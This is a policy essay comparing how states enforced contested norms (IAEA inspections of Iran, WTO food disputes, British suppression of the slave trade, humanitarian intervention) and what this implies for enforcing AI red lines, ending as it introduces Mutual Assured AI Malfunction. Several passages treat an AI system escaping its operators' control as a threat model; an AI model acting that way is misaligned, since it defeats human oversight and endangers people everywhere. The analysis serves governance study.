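Iran declared a fourth enrichment site, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

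### Inspection and diplomacy after the strikes

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes. By that November, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025), but not to the bombed ones. All inspections stopped in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station.

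Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It also complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the same information can reassure a rival or help it choose targets. The strikes probably made the problem worse by showing that inspected sites were not safe from attack.

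In a June 2026 memorandum, Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed with the United States that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment itself to later talks. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension instead of a permanent ban, while Iran wanted a shorter suspension. After a year of intermittent war, the two countries were bargaining over how long limits should last, as they had before 2015. By early December the talks had stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

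The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council again. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the move, saying it lacked a legal basis.

Iran's foreign ministry blamed the American and Israeli attacks for what the IAEA board called non-compliance (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security* (2026)). This reasonably explains some of the lost access, but the original finding came before the attacks and concerned older activities. Before the vote, the United States, Britain, France and Germany had argued in a joint statement that no technical or safety reason prevented inspections and that Iran could not suspend its obligations "under any circumstances" (UK government's *Implementation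 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

Comparing the 2006 and 2026 votes helps separate the effects of disagreement and rivalry. The margins were similar, and the quarrel over enrichment was essentially the same. But in 2006 Russia and China supported the referral, while in 2026 they cast two of the three votes against it. The main change was in their relations with the West. However, the strikes created a new disagreement over who was to blame for the lack of inspections, so rivalry may not explain the whole difference.

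### Hormones in beef

Disputes over food usually involve friendlier governments and smaller dangers. Since 1989 the European Union and its predecessor have banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, although the United States and Canada consider such beef safe.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, sets international food standards. In 1995 it approved standards for five of the six disputed hormones by 33 votes to 29. Codex standards are voluntary, but a country that follows them is presumed to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety. Under those rules, a country that wants stricter limits must base them on a scientific assessment of the risk.

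The United States and Canada challenged the European ban at the WTO and won. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, held that governments may choose a higher level of protection than Codex and may rely on a respected minority of scientists, but that their evidence must address the specific risk in question. One expert had estimated that perhaps one in a million women would develop breast cancer from eating hormone-treated beef. The judges gave this estimate little weight because the expert's own research did not address that risk.

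The WTO then allowed the United States to retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada against goods worth C$11.3 million. The United States imposed 100 percent tariffs on products including Roquefort cheese and truffles. Europe kept the ban through a decade of tariffs. In 2009 the two sides settled the dispute by giving hormone-free beef better access to the European market, and the United States later removed the tariffs.

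The WTO could reach a ruling and authorise a penalty without persuading Europe that the beef was safe, because Europe had accepted the WTO's authority in advance. But the penalty was far too small to change a popular policy. The United States has since blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. Unless the two sides have made other arrangements, the loser can now prevent a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

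### Ractopamine

An even closer vote followed on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. An international expert committee had concluded that small residues were safe. The European Food Safety Authority disagreed in 2009, partly because the main human study had involved only six healthy young men, one of whom withdrew when his heart began to race. Codex members argued for several years without reaching consensus, then in July 2012 adopted a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram of meat by 69 votes to 67.

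The EU, China and Russia kept their bans after losing the vote. The result gave exporters a stronger legal case at the WTO, but the United States never challenged these bans there, possibly because it expected another victory that would change nothing. The importers' market power still changed how American farmers raised pigs. By early 2020, several of the largest American pork companies had stopped using ractopamine so that they could sell to China.

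Experts did disagree about what the same limited evidence showed, but each side's position also suited its commercial interests. The United States exports a lot of meat, and European and Chinese farmers gain from less foreign competition. Neither case shows clearly how much the scientific disagreement mattered relative to those interests.

### How much agreement each route needed

| Enforcement route | Whose agreement it needed | What followed |
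|---|---|---|
| OPCW vote against Syria | Two-thirds of votes cast | Syria lost its vote but stayed a member |
| Security Council action on Iran | Nine members, with no veto | Sanctions in 2006; deadlock in 2026 |
| The 2015 nuclear deal | Iran and the other parties | Verified limits, until the United States left and Iran began exceeding them |
| WTO ruling on hormones | All members, in advance, to the court's authority | Ten years of retaliatory tariffs, and the ban survived |
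| Import bans on ractopamine | Nobody else's | Some foreign producers stopped using it |
| Strikes on Syria and Iran | Only the attackers' | Damaged facilities; in Iran, much less inspection |

None of these routes required the accused government to agree that it had done something dangerous. The collective routes depended on earlier agreement about who would decide. States reach such agreement more easily before they know who will be accused. It is harder to reach for AI, because the United States and China already know that a strict rule would mainly restrict their own companies.

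The cases also make enforcement amid disagreement look easier than it is, because all of them involve treaties that governments concluded. They provide little evidence about dangers on which disagreement prevented any treaty, and AI may still be one of those dangers.

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposes an AI agency modelled on the IAEA to enforce red lines, with weaponised and uncontainable AI as the most obvious candidates. States would share the benefits of the technology in return for limits on its dangerous uses. Iran's case shows a weakness in this bargain, because NPT members still disagree, more than fifty years after the treaty took effect, over whether the benefits include the capability that makes a bomb possible. An AI agreement would face the same problem with far more capabilities. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a hospital may also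 find them for the hospital's attackers.

Evidence is also harder to obtain for AI. OPCW chemists could compare sarin from an attack with a stockpile they had helped to remove, and IAEA inspectors could weigh uranium. The main evidence of what an AI model did may be logs that its developer controls. Developers can also copy a model easily, whereas Iran needed years and large factories to enrich its uranium. Proposed attacks on AI projects may therefore fail to destroy a model if they damage only one data centre.

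The food cases are a poor guide to the most serious AI risks, because a country can protect its people from hormones by refusing to import treated beef. American ranchers can raise some cattle without hormones for Europe while using them for other markets. A developer can similarly adapt a chatbot to one country's rules on political speech. But if an AI system escapes its operators' control, a country that banned the product may suffer as much as one that allowed it.

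These procedures were also slow. The OPCW took almost five years to name the attacker in Douma, and nine years passed between Europe's import ban on hormone-treated meat and the WTO's final ruling on it. The evidence in both cases was still relevant when the decisions came, but a ruling on an AI model may come after newer models have replaced it.

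## Contested rights regimes: the slave trade and humanitarian intervention

Governments have sometimes used force abroad to protect foreigners while other governments denied their right to do so. For sixty years, Britain worked to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, often despite foreign protests. Since the 1990s, governments have argued over humanitarian intervention, the use of force in another country to stop atrocities there.

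### Treaties and courts against the slave trade

In 1807, Britain and the United States each passed a law banning its own citizens from the slave trade. British ships had been carrying about half of the enslaved people transported. If other countries kept trading, their merchants would take over the business and their sugar plantations would undercut British ones. Britain therefore had a commercial as well as a moral reason to want a universal ban.

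At first the British navy acted alone. During the Napoleonic Wars, international law let a country at war search neutral ships, and British captains used this right to look for slaves. In 1808 they captured the *Amedie*, an American ship taking 105 people to Cuba. A British appeal court admitted that Britain could not make laws for other countries, but it presumed the trade illegal unless the owner could show that his own country allowed it. American law did not allow it, so the owner lost the ship and the captives went free.

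Britain's right to search foreign ships ended with the war. In 1817, a British judge overturned the navy's seizure of a French slave ship, *Le Louis*, even though France had also banned the trade. He held that the French ban did not entitle Britain to enforce it on French ships in peacetime. Agreement on the rule gave neither country a right to act against the other's violators.

Martinez's *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* describes how Britain therefore sought other countries' consent. The Congress of Vienna had condemned the trade in 1815 but provided no means of stopping it. In 1817 and 1818, Britain used threats, cash payments and moral persuasion to get Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands to sign treaties that provided one. Under each treaty, either country's navy could search the other's merchant ships and bring suspected slavers before a "mixed court"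 with one judge from each country. If the judges disagreed, an arbitrator from one of the two countries, chosen by lot, cast the deciding vote. The governments had thus agreed on how to settle disagreements over a verdict before any case arose.

The mixed courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. In their busiest years they may have dealt with one in every five or six ships in the Atlantic slave trade. The court at Freetown, in the British colony of Sierra Leone, heard most of the cases. In Cuba and Brazil, officials let employers hold several thousand of the freed people in "apprenticeships" that amounted to slavery.

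Under the early treaties, a slave ship could escape condemnation if it had no slaves on board when the navy caught it, even if it was sailing to Africa full of shackles. In 1835 Spain accepted an "equipment clause", which let the courts condemn an empty ship if it was fitted out for slaving. A naval officer who had served on the west African coast told Parliament that the trade there fell a great deal after this change. The clause extended the rule from carrying slaves to being equipped to carry them, much as some proposed AI red lines would cover capabilities as well as behaviours. However, shackles were better evidence of wrongdoing than advanced chips are, because few honest merchants needed shackles and many harmless businesses need chips.

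France and the United States were a bigger problem, because slave traders could avoid the treaties by flying a French or American flag. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831 but insisted on trying French ships in its own courts. In 1845, after an outcry at home, it withdrew from the searches as well. The United States had treated slave trading as piracy, punishable by death, since 1820, but it refused to let the British navy search American ships. Such searches had helped cause the War of 1812. President James Monroe also considered the mixed courts incompatible with the US Constitution.

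In 1840, the American and British commanders off west Africa agreed on their own to hand captured ships over to each other. The US government disavowed the agreement the next year and protested about British searches. The British government then ordered its officers to leave American ships alone, even if they had slaves on board. The two governments did not sign a treaty with search rights and mixed courts until 1862, when Abraham Lincoln's administration wanted to keep Britain from siding with the Confederacy in the Civil War. By then, the United States had accepted the ban on the slave trade for more than fifty years without accepting Britain's way of enforcing it. The treaty's courts never heard a case, mainly because slave traders stopped using the American flag.

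### Force against Portugal and Brazil

Britain treated weaker countries differently. When talks with Portugal on a stricter treaty failed, Parliament passed an act in 1839 that let the navy seize Portuguese slave ships and British courts condemn them. Britain's legal case relied on a strained reading of the 1817 treaty. The foreign secretary, Viscount Palmerston, wrote privately that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", because Britain would like several of its colonies. Portugal called the act "a flagrant violation of international law" but did not fight. In 1842 it signed a stricter treaty and then began to prosecute slave traders in earnest.

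Brazil let its treaty with Britain lapse in 1845. The British Parliament responded with a similar act, arguing that an older treaty had declared the slave trade piracy and that any country could punish pirates. The Royal Navy seized many more Brazilian ships, but the trade grew anyway, partly because Britain had cut its tariffs on Brazilian sugar. In 1850 British warships began attacking slave ships inside Brazilian harbours and exchanged shots with a fort. That September, Brazil passed a new law against the trade and began to enforce it. Slave imports fell from more than 30,000 in 1850 to about 5,000 in 1851 and none in 1853.

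The timing suggests that force mattered, but it was not the only cause, since Brazilian opinion had been turning against the trade for years. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, calls the show of force the catalyst and adds that Brazil had come to see itself as outside the community of civilised states. One Brazilian leader said the country could not resist the "torrent" of treaties. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same campaign that governments should use force sparingly, if at all, because the outcome depends so much on conditions in the target country.

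| Country | What it accepted by treaty | What Britain did without its consent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Searches and mixed courts, 1817 | Seized ships from 1839 | Stricter treaty in 1842, then prosecutions |
| Brazil | Searches and mixed courts, until 1845 | Seized ships, then attacked them in harbour | Brazil ended the trade itself |
| Spain (Cuba) | Searches and mixed courts, 1817 | No comparable campaign | The trade revived in the 1850s and ended in the 1860s |
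| France | Searches only, 1831 to 1845 | Seized ships in wartime | France patrolled with its own warships |
| United States | Own patrols, 1842; searches and mixed courts, 1862 | Seized ships in wartime; backed down in 1841 | The American flag sheltered slave traders until 1862 |

When other governments consented, Britain could lawfully search their ships in peacetime and use courts whose judgments those governments usually respected. But consent alone did not make the Spanish, Portuguese or Brazilian authorities stop slave traders from landing and selling people, and the trade to each market ended only once local officials did so. In Brazil, British force helped persuade them to act. In Cuba, Britain held back partly because it feared giving the United States an excuse to annex the island. Whether Britain used force depended more on the strength of the target and its friends than on how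 much the target disagreed with Britain.

Doubts about legality could weaken enforcement even within Britain. In 1840 a British captain, Joseph Denman, burned the storehouses of Spanish slave traders at Gallinas, on the west African coast, with the agreement of the local chief. The slave trade in the area collapsed. A new foreign secretary then circulated a legal opinion that such raids were unlawful, and when the slave traders heard about it, they resumed the trade. One of them sued Denman for £180,000, and Denman did not win the case until 1848.

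### What the campaign cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996. Kaufmann and Pape know of no costlier moral action by a state in modern history.

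The estimate overstates the cost of enforcing a norm abroad because it also includes Britain's cost of obeying the norm at home, which was much larger. Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent of national income a year. Most of the rest came from business that Britain lost by giving up the slave trade and slavery itself, including 0.55 percent from the trade and its supplies and 0.54 percent from lower exports to the British West Indies.

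Foreign governments suspected that Britain's real aim in suppressing the slave trade was to control the seas. Kaufmann and Pape find little evidence for this, since the campaign brought no noticeable gain in wealth or power and its west African bases were far from Britain's main trade routes. The suspicion still damaged relations. The quarrel over searches helped to keep Britain and France apart in the 1840s, and there was a war scare with the United States in 1841. Britain's best answer was that it gave other countries the right to search British ships too. Martinez thinks this willingness to accept the same rules gave the campaign much of its legitimacy.

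Britain persisted despite foreign disagreement. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that the disagreement may even have helped, because a country working with partners asks whether it is doing more than its share, whereas a country working alone can come to see the cause as a matter of national pride. They attribute Britain's persistence mainly to domestic politics. Protestant groups outside the established church saw slavery as one of England's sins, and they sometimes held the balance between the main parties. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan that gives more weight to conviction. It found that ideology was the main factor in parliamentary votes on whether to keep the patrols. In 1850 the House of Commons voted to keep them by 232 to 154.

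### Kosovo and the responsibility to protect

By the 1990s, the UN Charter had made actions like Britain's much harder to justify. In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. No NATO member had been attacked, and the Security Council had not authorised force because Russia and China opposed it. But when Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, the Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3.

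An independent commission later called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". Most international lawyers came to a similar view, according to Lee (2014), in *The Law of War and the Responsibility to Protect Civilians*. But in September 1999 the Group of 77, which represented 132 developing countries, condemned "the so-called right of humanitarian intervention". The Non-Aligned Movement, a largely overlapping group, was split. According to an essay from the New Lines Institute, its Islamic members overwhelmingly supported NATO, which was defending a mostly Muslim population, while others, including India and Cuba, did not.

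Canada then backed a commission led by Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. Its 2001 report replaced the right to intervene with a "responsibility to protect". Under this principle, each state must protect its own people, and if it fails, the responsibility passes to other countries acting together. In *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point*, Thakur (2024), who was one of the commissioners, considers this much more than a change of name, because the new principle starts from what victims need instead of what intervening states may do.

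The commission's wording did not reassure enough governments, and no UN venue would host the report's launch in New York. Governments agreed at a UN summit in 2005, after the proposal was narrowed further.

| Text | What could justify force | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo commission | Severe and sustained violations of human rights or humanitarian law, or great suffering caused by a state's collapse | The Security Council, or others as a last resort |
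| 2001 report | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or feared | Preferably the Security Council, but others if it failed to act in a shocking case |
| 2005 UN summit | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity | The Security Council only, case by case |

The summit text also required that peaceful means be inadequate and that national authorities be "manifestly failing" to protect their people. Every UN member accepted the text, even though the American-led invasion of Iraq two years earlier had made many of them more suspicious of intervention.

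The shorter list helped because it contained only crimes already recognised in international law, so governments could see roughly what they were accepting. The change in who could authorise force probably mattered at least as much. The 2001 report had already narrowed the list to mass killing and ethnic cleansing, but it did not win governments over while it allowed action without the Council. Four years of lobbying may also explain part of the difference.

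Governments then defended the limits of the list. In 2008, after a cyclone in Myanmar, the Council did not authorise intervention even though the military government was obstructing foreign aid, which implied that natural disasters fell outside the principle. At a General Assembly debate in 2009, China insisted that the principle covered only the four crimes. The Assembly's president, a strong critic of the principle, had hoped the debate would discredit it. However, only a handful of countries, including Venezuela, Cuba and North Korea, wanted to abandon it.

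### Libya and Syria

In March 2011, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was threatening to crush an uprising in Benghazi. The Security Council voted ten to none to authorise force to protect civilians, with Russia, China, Brazil, India and Germany abstaining. The New Lines essay describes the intervention as more preventive than reactive, because the kind of massacre that traditionally justified humanitarian intervention had not yet happened.

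NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, whom they killed that October. Russia, China and several other countries complained that NATO had treated permission to protect civilians as permission to change a government. NATO members replied that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi's forces were attacking them. The two sides disagreed about how far other countries may go to prevent a massacre, which the resolution had left unclear, but neither argued that a government may massacre its people.

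The dispute soon affected the Security Council's response to Syria, where government forces were shooting protesters. In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the repression, and the Russian ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Brazil, India and South Africa, which had also criticised NATO's conduct, abstained. In February 2012, supporters tried again with a text stating that it did not authorise military force. India and South Africa voted in favour, and the resolution had 13 of the 15 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it.

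These votes help to separate honest disagreement from rivalry. India and South Africa's fear of another Libya seems to have been real, since they changed their votes when the text addressed it. Russia did not change its vote, and it had other reasons to protect the Syrian government, which was an old ally and hosted a Russian naval base. Russia and China had also vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before the intervention in Libya. That intervention gave them a better argument, and for a few months other states also withheld their support for a resolution on Syria.

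The war lasted until 2024, and the UN human rights office estimated that it killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years. The vetoes explain only part of the inaction. Western governments were reluctant to fight another war in the Middle East, and the resolutions that Russia and China blocked in 2011 and 2012 would have brought condemnation and pressure, not troops. When the United States and its allies struck Syrian government targets without the Council's approval, they were punishing the use of chemical weapons and did not try to stop the wider killing.

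### Disputes over validity and application

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguished disputes over a norm's validity from disputes over its application, using the responsibility to protect as one of their original examples. A government that says "this is not genocide" or "force would make it worse" disputes only the application, while one that says the treatment of its people is nobody else's business disputes the validity. In 2013 Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that disputes over application had strengthened the responsibility to protect. *Is the R2P Failing?* (2019) similarly argues that such disputes can help a norm when governments learn from them.

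Later events give this some support. Thakur reports that nobody at the UN has tried to rescind the principle and that policymakers no longer seriously contest it. But he also writes that it has rarely been mentioned since the wars in Libya and Syria, except in occasional complaints that nobody has invoked it. Governments can evidently keep endorsing a norm after they stop using its strongest provision. They also learned little from Libya. In November 2011, Brazil proposed closer supervision of how states use a mandate to protect civilians, which would have directly addressed the complaint about NATO, but the Council never adopted the idea.

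*International Norm Disputes* partly allows for this, because it argues that disputes over application do harm once they become permanent. The arguments about Syria lasted 13 years. But nobody can tell in advance which disputes will last that long, so the theory explains deadlocks better than it predicts them.

The slave trade fits the distinction less neatly. Early in the nineteenth century, some governments rejected the ban itself. In 1807 the Portuguese foreign minister called it "utterly impracticable" even to discourage the trade. The ban still became universal, so disputes over validity do not always weaken norms. *International Norm Disputes* found that in its historical cases the outcome depended on the relative power of the challengers, and the country with the world's strongest navy supported the ban.

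By the 1840s hardly any government defended the slave trade in public, and most disputes were over application, such as searches, courts and treaty wording. Some of these disputes improved the rules, as the equipment clause shows. But slave ships carried an average of about 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. Agreement that the trade was wrong did little for those people as long as governments disagreed about who could stop a ship, or did not want to stop it themselves.

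Openly defending atrocities is politically damaging, so a government that rejects a norm against them will usually say instead that the norm does not apply in this case. Brazilian officials in 1845 were unwilling to defend the slave trade and said that Brazil would suppress it under its own laws, but Brazil did not do so for another five years. Counting governments' stated objections to a norm therefore probably understates how many reject it.

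### Whether disagreement shielded abusers or restrained the powerful

Critics have attacked the requirement for Security Council approval from both sides. Lee points to Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003 and 2004, and Syria as places where mass killing happened or continued because the Council did not act. He argues that international custom already lets a state use force without the Council's approval to stop another government from exterminating civilians, provided the force is proportionate and other means have failed. Most lawyers do not accept this exception. It is also narrow, since Lee would still require the Council's approval or self-defence to justify intervention against ethnic cleansing or the mere possession of weapons of mass destruction.

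Rwanda is the most powerful example of the harm inaction can do, but a weak example of disagreement. Rwanda's government, which held a seat on the Security Council, claimed that the killing was a domestic matter, but few members supported it. The greater problem was that no major power wanted to send troops. American officials had instructions to avoid calling the killings genocide, partly because the word would have increased pressure to act. They had little doubt about what was happening, so avoiding the word was closer to an excuse than a disagreement over whether the killings were genocide.

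Cunliffe (2010) argues in *Dangerous duties* that because the responsibility to protect falls on the whole international community, no particular state has to act and none can be blamed for failing to. Powerful states will therefore decide when it applies, Cunliffe argues, and can now present their choice as a duty. Cunliffe compares the loss of a country's right to be left alone to the loss of the presumption of innocence.

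Recent history partly supports this complaint. Russia invoked the responsibility to protect when it invaded Georgia in 2008, and in 2014 it said it was protecting ethnic Russians in Crimea. But neither operation had the Council's approval, so both broke the terms of the 2005 text. They are better evidence for keeping the approval requirement than for abandoning the principle. Lee's exception would not cover Crimea, where nobody was exterminating civilians, but a government willing to invent a threat to ethnic Russians could also falsely claim that they were being exterminated.

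Both sets of critics describe the same pattern, in which power decided which violators faced force. Syria had a permanent member of the Security Council willing to protect it, and Libya did not. Russia, Serbia's ally, was too weak to stop NATO in 1999. Britain attacked ships in Brazilian harbours but would not board American ships. Power decided who faced force even though some of these governments had done terrible things and others intervened for decent reasons. Disagreement affected how lawful the intervention looked, how many countries supported it, and whether the next one was possible.

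### What carries over to AI

The narrowing of the responsibility to protect suggests that a short list of AI red lines would win more support than a long one, especially if it used definitions that governments already accept. A ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons could build on an existing treaty, but loss of control has no comparable definition. The Libyan case suggests that negotiators should also settle what enforcement may aim to do. If states authorised a coalition to disable one dangerous model, and the coalition went on to destroy the country's whole AI industry, they would be unlikely to authorise anything similar again.

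The 2005 solution to the question of who may authorise intervention would work badly for AI. It leaves the decision to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, each have a veto. Nobody could safely force either country to comply, which was also true of the United States and France in the 1840s but not of Portugal or Brazil. An AI company could move to a country outside an agreement, much as slave traders changed flags, so one major power's refusal to join would matter more than the refusals of many small countries.

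Britain had already given up the slave trade when it asked others to do the same, and it let them search its ships. No government has that advantage with AI. The United States and China would be trying to police an activity that both still pursue. An American demand to inspect Chinese data centres would be more credible if Chinese inspectors could visit American ones, but AI companies have much more to hide from inspectors than merchant shipowners did.

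AI differs from these cases most importantly in who suffers. The slave trade mainly harmed enslaved Africans, and the atrocities in Kosovo, Libya and Syria mainly harmed people living there. Outside governments had to justify acting for someone else's sake, and their own citizens had to accept the burden. Some AI harms would be similar, such as a government's use of AI to persecute a minority at home. But a system that escaped its operators' control, or helped someone start a pandemic, could kill people in countries that had no part in developing or using it. Those countries would have a stronger claim to a say in how others develop AI, and more reason to pay for enforcement. Rivals would also have more reason to suspect their motives, since a country that feared for its own safety would gain directly from stopping another country's project.

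A stronger claim to a say does not give a country the right to use force. If a foreign AI agent is attacking a country's hospitals, that country may be able to argue self-defence, but one that only fears what a foreign laboratory might build has not yet suffered any harm. Even Lee's exception would not help it, because that exception covers governments that are already killing people or about to, not those that merely have the means.

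## Arguments for and against acting alone

Philosophers have long argued about when one country may use force inside another. Most had oppression and civil war in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a danger that crosses borders.

### Non-intervention and its exceptions

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that a free country should not normally send troops to help another people overthrow its own rulers. People who have not won their own freedom seldom keep it, he wrote, so foreigners can rarely be confident that intervention will do any good. He also thought it as criminal to start a war for an idea as for territory or revenue.

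Mill made exceptions to his rule against intervention for self-defence, for countering another country's intervention, and for some long civil wars. He also condemned aggressive war for a country's own interest, except to avert "an obviously impending wrong". A government that attacks a foreign AI project because it fears for its own citizens would appeal to this last exception, and the dispute would then be over whether the wrong was obviously impending. Mill also denied the rule's protection to peoples he called "barbarians". Letting responsible governments police irresponsible ones carries a similar risk, since the powerful usually decide which is which.

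Walzer argues in *The Moral Standing of States* that foreign armies must stay out of a state because it is where a people governs itself. He bases this protection on the rights of the people now living in the community, not on any right of their government. He therefore allows intervention against a massacre, because a government that turns on its own people no longer represents them.

John Rawls reached a similar position by starting from people's disagreements. Free societies produce many incompatible religious and philosophical doctrines, and Rawls came to accept that many of them are reasonable, as *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics* (2018) explains. In *The Law of Peoples*, he extended this tolerance to countries that are not liberal democracies. He gave a short list of human rights: life, including subsistence and security; freedom from slavery and forced labour, with some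 liberty of conscience; personal property; and equal treatment of similar cases under the law. In his view, a government that respects these rights is safe from forceful intervention on human rights grounds, even if it holds no elections.

Everything on Rawls's list concerns how a government treats the people it rules. The list would cover a government that used AI to persecute a minority, but not one that respected its citizens' rights while letting a company build a system that might escape and harm foreigners. Rawls dealt with threats to other countries separately, under self-defence.

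### When the feared harm would fall on outsiders

Suppose country A's voters accept some chance that an AI system will escape human control in return for faster economic growth. Self-determination gives them the right to take that risk for themselves, but they have also imposed it on the people of country B, who had no vote and may get little of the growth. Mill's argument doesn't protect country A either, because country B doesn't claim to know what is good for country A's people.

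One country has taken such a risk on everyone's behalf before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that, and the rest of the world had no say in the decision.

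Rawls's argument for tolerance gives country A little support, because it concerns differences over religion and the good life, which evidence is unlikely to settle. Disagreement about AI risk is partly about facts and partly about how much danger to accept. Country B can respect country A's opinion on both and still object to bearing the danger, so reasonable disagreement is not enough to give country A a right to be left alone.

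If well-informed people who have seen the same evidence think the danger is small, country B should be less confident that it is large. This argument for restraint rests on the chance that country B is wrong, so it weakens as the evidence improves, unlike an argument based on the right to self-determination.

One objection to restraint is that it isn't neutral. If country A puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, country B puts it at 1 in 10, and country B does nothing, everyone lives with the consequences of country A's estimate. Mill made the general point that a refusal to intervene can need as much justification as an intervention. The objection is right, but it doesn't follow that country B may impose its own estimate by force.

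An attack is certain to harm people who may have done nothing wrong, such as a data centre's staff or the patients of a hospital that uses it, while the size of the danger it removes is disputed. Country B must also be willing to let others act on the same principle. If sincere alarm were enough to justify an attack, country A could bomb country B's laboratories whenever country A's experts were alarmed. Country B has other ways to press its view, including market bans and sanctions.

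The best defence of intervention is that country B can compensate country A for wrongly destroying a data centre, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills most people. This argument is strong if the danger is likely and the attack will stay limited. However, a war between nuclear powers could also be irreversible, so country B has to compare two catastrophes whose probabilities are uncertain. Neither country has a good claim to make that comparison alone, which is a reason to use a procedure that both would accept before they know whose estimate will prevail.

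### Making preventive force accountable

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) argue that preventive force is justifiable only within institutions that make governments answer for their claims. They define preventive force as military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent.

A government that wanted to act would first make a contract with a diverse group of states, present its evidence to the UN Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body judge the operation afterwards. If that body found that the government had exaggerated the threat or used too much force, the government would face penalties. It could deposit money in advance to guarantee payment. If the body found that the threat had been real, the states that had opposed action could face penalties instead. This answers the objection about inaction, because states would risk a penalty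 by blocking an intervention.

Buchanan has also argued that self-defence need not wait until an attack is imminent. As Banta (2018) summarises the reasoning in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, defensive force is made legitimate by evidence that someone is "wrongfully imposing a dire risk", which can be true long before any harm occurs. The phrase fits the fear of runaway AI well, but governments that disagree about AI safety would disagree about whether the risk is dire and whether imposing it is wrongful.

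Michael Doyle's related proposal weighs the expected harm, its likelihood, and the legitimacy and legality of the response. According to Banta, strength on one standard can make up for weakness on another. This could be very permissive for AI, because if the feared harm is the death of everyone, even a small likelihood might seem sufficient. Governments disagree most about that likelihood.

Reviewing an operation afterwards would also be harder for AI than for ordinary weapons. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, inspectors could search for the weapons the United States had said were there. If country B destroyed an unfinished AI model, a commission could check whether country B had described the project accurately, but not whether the finished model would have escaped, as country B had forecast. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute differed even on how to classify an incident that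 had already happened and for which complete transcripts were available.

Banta reviews several other criticisms. David Luban fears that any general rule allowing force against distant threats would permit too many wars, though he sympathises with the idea of new institutions. Richard Tuck doubts that the procedure would bind powerful states unless it amounted to a world sovereign. Buchanan replies that states wanting allies and credibility would have good reason to submit to the procedure. Banta's own objection is that preventive war leaves the people it defeats with a justified grievance, which makes a just peace harder to achieve. Banta thinks the proposed institutions do too little about this.

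Buchanan and Keohane would let a government blocked by a veto take its case to a coalition of democratic states. The most serious difficulty in applying this to AI is that the coalition would exclude China. In a dispute over a Chinese laboratory, the United States could seek approval mainly from its friends. China would have no reason to accept the verdict and could form a coalition of its own. Buchanan and Keohane later reconsidered whether the Security Council is a legitimate body for such decisions in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*.

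In *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, Fabre (2024) considers when outsiders should intervene in wars between states to stop or deter an aggressor. Fabre would keep the UN Security Council's monopoly on authorising force but let a separate body decide whether force was warranted, and would also have failures to intervene reviewed. Fabre concludes that staying out militarily may be right even for the gravest threats to peace, because leaders act under great uncertainty and a clash between great powers could be cataclysmic. The same concerns apply to an attack on a great power's AI project.

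### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategic case for acting alone assumes that governments will do so whatever philosophers recommend. Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and colleagues including Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argue that the great powers are already vulnerable to a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate.

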